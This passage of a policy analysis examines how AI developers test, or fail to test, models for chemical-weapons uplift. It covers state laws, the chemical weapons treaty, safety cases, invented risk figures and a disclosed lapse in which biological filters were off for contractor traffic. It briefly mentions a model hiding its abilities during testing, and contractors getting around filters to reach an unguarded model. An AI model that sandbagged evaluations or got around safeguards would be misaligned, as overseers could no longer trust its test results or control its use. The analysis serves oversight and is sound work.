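Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 falls far short of what is needed to protect the public, partly because it doesn't require developers to reduce the risks they find. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's legislators dropped a requirement for third-party audits from the final law. The New York office that administers the law can consider further reporting requirements, so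 it could ask developers to list which hazards they tested. The lists would reveal gaps in chemical testing, but developers wouldn't have to fill them.

### Audits in Illinois from 2028

Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. How much they help with chemical weapons will depend on what the auditors check. If they only compare a developer's conduct with its framework, a company that promised only biology tests and ran them will pass without testing for chemical risks. An auditor who also judges whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions would have to ask why a biology score is good evidence about chemical risks.

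If a company has promised chemical tests, even a narrow audit would be useful. An auditor with access to the records could confirm, without publishing anything dangerous, that the company ran tests it has not made public.

### What the chemical weapons treaty requires of states

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states. They may not develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, or help "in any way" anyone to do so. They must also apply these bans to people and companies through criminal law.

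The ban on helping others is the part most relevant to AI developers. In the United States, knowingly helping someone make a chemical weapon is a crime. A company that releases a model without testing its chemistry capabilities isn't knowingly helping anyone do this, even if a customer later misuses the model. American courts can treat people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it, but only if they had strong grounds for suspicion. An ordinary decision to test biology first would be very unlikely to meet that standard.

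The OPCW enforces the treaty mainly by checking states' declarations and inspecting sites that handle relevant chemicals. A member state can also request a surprise inspection of a site in another member state if it suspects a violation there. These powers are for finding weapons and the means of producing them. Inspectors have no basis for demanding a company's test results, because a language model is not a chemical or a munition and leaving it untested does not breach the treaty.

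A developer could therefore test only biology, or nothing at all, without violating the Convention. The treaty sets a minimum for national controls on chemical weapons, so a member state could choose to require chemistry tests under its own law.

### What the OPCW's advisers recommend

The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the findings of 15 experts who spent 2025 studying how AI affects the treaty. They wrote that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but they wanted it to take an active role, for example by joining international discussions on AI rules.

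The experts' brief discussion of testing AI models for dangerous abilities concerns specialised software that helps chemists plan how to make molecules. They considered a proposal that developers of biological design tools run "red-flag" evaluations to find models that could greatly help with a serious attack, and thought that suppliers of chemistry software might do something similar before release. They listed such tests as a possible measure, along with checks on users' identity and filters for dangerous requests.

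The experts made 16 recommendations, but none is for developers to test their models for chemical-weapons risks. The closest is that the OPCW keep a list of chemistry software suppliers, warn them about the risks and encourage them to manage those risks actively. The experts also recommend a list of warning signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries. The AI models they recommend evaluating are tools that could help the OPCW detect and identify chemicals.

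The focus on specialised software leaves out much of what general-purpose models can do. The experts noted the concern that such models could make chemical weapons easier to design, but they did not propose a way to test for this. They also advised the OPCW to hire data scientists and software engineers, which suggests it would need new staff before it could examine a leading model itself.

The experts suggested that the OPCW could contribute to certification standards meant to prevent the misuse of AI in chemistry. Such a standard could include a chemistry test written by chemical weapons specialists, and the AI Office or an American state could then refer to the standard in its rules. Until a government did so, companies would be free to ignore it.

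## What a safety claim is worth when a hazard is untested

The law mostly lets developers choose their own tests, so readers have to work out how much a safety claim covers. It covers only what the evidence supports. If tests put a model below the danger level for biological weapons, readers can conclude nothing about chemical weapons from that result unless the developer adds an argument linking the two.

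### The step from biology to chemistry

A developer that uses only biology tests to rate both biological and chemical hazards is assuming that a model that can't give serious help with biological weapons can't give it with chemical ones either. This assumption is easy to leave unstated when a heading such as "CB evaluations" covers both fields. A developer that relies on it should state it and give evidence for it.

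A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. They start by listing hazards, and the later steps deal only with the hazards on that list, so a reviewer has to check whether the list is complete as well as whether the developer has dealt with each item.

A safety claim also needs more than a list of hazards. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the company preparing it had left about 30% of the hazards on its list unclassified. A chemical hazard named in a threshold but not tested is much like those unclassified hazards.

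### Whether the list is complete

In the part of its August 2026 risk report about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, Anthropic addressed whether its list of threats was complete. It had listed eight ways a misaligned model could cause a disaster, and it made a claim titled "Threat modeling is sufficient". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi rejects that claim and doubts that ruling out those eight rules out everything else. thezvi would consider the list better evidence if Anthropic had not had the same eight dangers in mind when it designed its defences.

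thezvi is more open to this approach for weapons, because there may be a fixed set of bottlenecks and pathways that a company can list and check. That seems right. Nobody can name every way an AI system might misbehave, but the usual grouping of weapons has only four kinds, and a developer can write down what it did about each. Even so, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the August report's treatment of chemical and biological weapons as less formalised than its treatment of misalignment.

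A company can also narrow its list of hazards openly. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists only chemical and biological weapons as having thresholds in the company's main safety policy, so readers know that the ratings leave out radiological and nuclear weapons.

Problems arise when a safety conclusion covers more than the listed hazards. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from each of its four priority threats as low and, with those ratings in mind, judged that its AI development passed a "societal cost-benefit test". Such a test should also count harms outside those four categories, but the ratings don't show how much those harms would add to the total.

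### Combined risk, worked with invented numbers

Suppose a developer wants to know how likely it is that its model will contribute to at least one successful attack in the coming years. It has tested three hazard domains and can defend an upper limit of 1% for each. It has not tested the fourth, and its best guess for an upper limit there is 5%. If the four risks are independent, the upper limit for the total is:

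1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95) = about 7.8%

Now suppose that years of further work on the three tested domains bring each of them down to 0.1%:

1 − (0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.95) = about 5.3%

The developer has made the three tested domains ten times safer, but this removed only a third of the total risk. If it had instead left those domains unchanged and reduced the risk in the fourth, untested domain to 1%, the total would have fallen by half, to 3.9%. Even eliminating all risk in the three tested domains would leave a total of 5%.

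The guess of 5% is the least reliable number in the calculation. The table shows what happens if it is wrong.

| Upper limit for the untested domain | Total, with the tested three at 1% each | Total, with the tested three at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 7.8% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 22.4% | 20.2% |

More work on the tested domains lowers the total by two or three points in every row, while changing the guess about the untested domain moves it by up to 19 points.

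Independence is a doubtful assumption, because a single way around a company's filters might give access to all four domains at once. But this makes little difference here, because however closely the risks are linked, the total must lie between the largest of them, which is 5%, and their sum, which is 8% in the first case and 5.3% in the second.

A test doesn't make a model safer by itself, but it might show the developer that the model needs stronger safeguards. If the test showed that the right figure for the fourth domain was 20%, the developer's claim would look worse but be closer to the truth.

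The calculation also counts every attack equally, however many people it kills, so it doesn't show which hazard a developer should work on first. It is relevant only to how likely a claim about all four hazards is to be wrong.

### The chemical half of the Mythos 5.1 finding

Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, also covers both biology and chemistry, since the model has to fall short in both to be below the threshold.

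In the last two sentences of the card's reasoning, Anthropic wrote that the model's weaknesses limit its ability to replace the experts needed for "novel biological weapons", then concluded that the model does not cross CB-2, which also covers chemical weapons. The mismatch may be loose wording, since three chemists took part in the red teaming, but the card's conclusions contain no separate argument about chemistry.

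The best argument for the chemical half is that most of the weaknesses have nothing to do with biology in particular:

- The model tended to settle on the same design however people asked.
- It went along with the user's framing of a problem, so weak questions got weak answers.
- It missed how errors build up over a long project.
- It almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misdescribed what a paper had found.

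A model with these faults would probably be a poor substitute for a leading chemist too. The red teamers also found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and figures for yield and dose that were guesses, though Anthropic did not say in which field. Mistakes about quantity should matter at least as much for a chemical weapon, because the attacker has to produce the whole amount.

A bigger problem is which version of the model the red teamers tested. The card's summary says all the evaluations ran on the final version, but the detailed section says the red teamers generally used an earlier one with its safeguards removed. Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version, and said this modestly reduced its confidence.

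For biology, the automated tests for CB-2 provide a partial check, because Anthropic ran them on the final version. That version matched the best human participants at predicting and designing RNA sequences, and it exceeded the benchmark for predicting how viral shells package. Anthropic therefore had to weigh strong scores against the experts' doubts, and readers can follow how it did so. For chemistry, Anthropic has only the experts' assessment, so no published result would show whether the released model is better at chemistry than the version they used.

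Anthropic's estimate of catastrophe risk doesn't help much with chemistry either. According to thezvi, the August report puts the chance that a capable group or state tries to develop a novel weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone uses the resulting weapon at 5–20% per decade. Multiplied together, these give a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. thezvi quotes an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such groups.

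thezvi thinks several of these figures are too low. For chemistry, the definition of success matters more, because thezvi takes it to mean something much worse than Covid-19. No known chemical weapon could do that much harm, so chemical attacks hardly enter the estimate. It could be exactly right about pandemics and leave a reader with no idea of the risk from novel chemical weapons. thezvi headed this part of the commentary "Biological and Technically Also Chemical Weapons Production".

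### What the outside reviewers concluded

In September 2026, outside reviewers assessed the published evidence and agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably does not reach CB-2. But they thought this finding depended far too much on the subjective judgement of a few experts. They expected this approach to become impractical as models improve, and were concerned that Anthropic had added no automated test for CB-2 since May.

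The reviewers also doubted that one of the biology tests had shown the model's full ability. In the RNA task, people had up to three hours, while the model had two hours of computing and a million tokens (units of text). The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. They asked Anthropic to give the model more computing time or show that more would make no difference.

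There was no automated chemistry test, so nobody can raise a similar doubt about one. The reviewers' agreement is therefore worth more for biology, where they could examine how each test worked, than for chemistry, where they had three experts' ratings. They did point out how few chemists there were.

Their strongest complaint was about access. Anthropic had given outside testers a version of the model to examine for other risks, but it disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks before the release. Anthropic has allowed much closer checks in other cases. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the February risk report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The September reviewers recommended that major releases get a review like SecureBio's,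 which examined the chemical and biological section of the same report.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports. The trust had not asked for one by August.

### Assuming the worst instead of testing

A developer can answer much of this criticism by skipping the chemical test, assuming that the model is dangerous and applying the safeguards anyway. A test is useful mainly because a bad result leads to safeguards, so a developer that already has them may learn little that would change its decision.

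When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on precautionary protections against certain tasks related to all four kinds of weapon, including chemical weapons, not only the kind it had tested. The September 2026 card makes this approach a general rule. Anthropic may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the safeguards for that threshold are already in place.

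Unlike testing, precaution doesn't take up scarce experts' time or create a set of dangerous questions and answers. It also protects against a model that hides its abilities during a test, provided that the safeguards don't depend on the model's cooperation. Its main drawback is that the filters will sometimes block requests from honest chemists.

There is some sign that strict safeguards work. Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) involved a model in the Fable or Mythos class, which have the strictest safeguards. But those models came out partway through the period the report covers, and fewer people had access to the Mythos versions, so the safeguards may explain only part of the difference.

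A developer that assumes its model is dangerous still has reasons to test it. The GovAI survey notes that evaluations also help developers refine their safeguards after release. The developer also has to decide how dangerous to assume the model is. Filters strict enough for a model at CB-1 may be too weak for one at CB-2, and without a chemistry test the developer has to guess which level its model has reached.

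The reply also depends on two conditions. The safeguards must cover chemistry, and they must be running wherever someone could misuse the model. The invented example shows why the second condition matters so much. For the untested domain, the remaining risk is:

5% × (share of attackers who meet no filter + share who meet one × share of those it fails to stop)

If every attacker meets a filter that stops 90% of them, the risk falls from 5% to 0.5%. If one attacker in five finds a route with no filter, the risk falls only to 1.4%. Closing that route would then lower it to 0.5%, while making the filter perfect would lower it only to 1%. The gap is worse if attackers look for the unfiltered route, because they will use it more often than ordinary users do.

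### Whether the safeguards cover chemistry

Anthropic's descriptions of its safeguards leave it unclear whether its filters cover chemical weapons. The May 2025 protections targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The September 2026 card lists one set of measures against both known chemical and known biological weapons, including real-time filters, access controls and a bug bounty. The company therefore probably has some filtering for chemistry.

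Other descriptions of the safeguards mention only biology. The card's summary says that Fable 5.1 has the same "biological safeguards" as Fable 5. Anthropic also decided to restrict access to Mythos 5.1's "dual-use research biology capabilities" as an extra protection, because the model's abilities were advanced even though it had not reached CB-2. This was a precaution in case Anthropic's finding on novel biological weapons was wrong. The card describes no such precaution for novel chemical weapons, although the evidence there was thinner.

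The little published evidence on performance has the same gap. The February bug bounty used only biological questions. Axios reported that models had helped towards chemical weapons, but this was in tests of the models' own behaviour, and a separate filter might have blocked that help. Anthropic could fill most of this gap by publishing the share of harmful chemical requests that its filters stop, as it did for biology in 2025.

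### Whether the safeguards are running

Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its biological filters had not run for eleven months on any traffic from the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. The gap began in May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, and ended in April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with a model.

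According to The Next Web, the cause was a marker meant for internal use that switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no flagged conversation reached a reviewer. Outside vendors had hired and vetted the contractors, and Anthropic wrote that many of these vendors could not have screened out "even CB-1 threat actors". It thought such a person could probably have got a job with one of them before April 2026, for example as a red teamer.

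Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, another 378 came from red teaming, and the remaining 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

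This is fairly reassuring about biology. The main weakness is that staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming conversations (a total found by subtraction), or about 8%. If 35 of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about one time in twenty. Most of these people were surely doing their jobs, but Anthropic thought an attacker could have used a red-teaming job as cover.

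Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. thezvi is less sure that short conversations are harmless, since an attacker stuck on a single problem might need only one good answer.

The search is much less reassuring about chemical weapons, because Anthropic had prompted Sonnet 5 to look only for harmful biological content. The model might still have flagged an obvious request for a chemical weapon. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether the same marker also switched off any chemical filters. A gap in testing can carry over into the investigation of a failure, because people look for the hazard they already had in mind.

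Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us", and it raised its February rating of the risk from known weapons from very low to low. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* gives the new rating as "low but not negligible". Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its February report, so the report's list of places to protect was incomplete, as a list of hazards can also be.

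The same platforms had a second failure, which shows that the first was not an isolated event. Contractors at a few vendors exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without its blocking filters for biology. Anthropic closed the route the day it received an outside tip. According to thezvi, someone who claims to have beaten the filters may well have gone around them rather than found a clever prompt to get through. Bug bounties test for such prompts, so they would not have found either problem.

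Precaution was still useful despite these failures, because the filters kept running for the public, who far outnumber the contractors. Anthropic also deserves credit for disclosing a fault that no outsider could have seen. But the failures show why precaution is a weaker substitute for testing than it first appears. If a test has shown that a model can't help with a weapon, that remains true when a filter fails, but if nobody has tested the model, the filter is the only protection, and when it fails the developer can't say how much danger people were in.

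### How to word an accurate claim

A developer can avoid most of these problems by describing its evidence accurately. For Mythos 5.1, where the chemical evidence was thin, Anthropic could have written: "Expert red teaming and automated tests suggest that the model can't replace a leading specialist in developing novel biological weapons. For chemical weapons, we rely on three experts, who disagreed about how much the model helps."

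The table gives invented wording for each of the four situations that people describe as "unevaluated".

| Situation | What the developer could write |
|---|---|
| Untested | "We have not tested this model for chemical weapons, and we know of nobody else who has. Our safety rating does not cover them." |
| Withheld | "A government institute tested this version for chemical weapons in August. It does not publish its results. We strengthened two safeguards on its advice." |
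| Inferred from another domain | "We tested biology only. We infer that the chemical risk is low because the two sets of scores have risen together in our past models. We last checked this in March." |
| Unreported | "We tested this model for chemical weapons and are keeping the results private for security reasons. An independent laboratory has read them and agrees with our rating." |

None of these sentences would help an attacker. The first is the most uncomfortable to publish, but it is the only one from which other testers can learn where their work would be most useful.

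A developer that relies on precaution should also state what it assumes and where its protection applies. It could write, "We treat the model as able to help with known chemical weapons. Our chemical filters cover all public traffic, but not our contractors' platforms." To write the second sentence, someone would have to check whether it was true, and that check might have found Anthropic's gap months earlier.

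Journalists and regulators usually can't tell whether a company didn't test for a hazard or tested for it and didn't report the results, so they need wording that is accurate in both cases. They can write "The company has published no chemical-weapons results for this model," because "The company did not test for chemical weapons" may be false. The company can then explain whether it tested.
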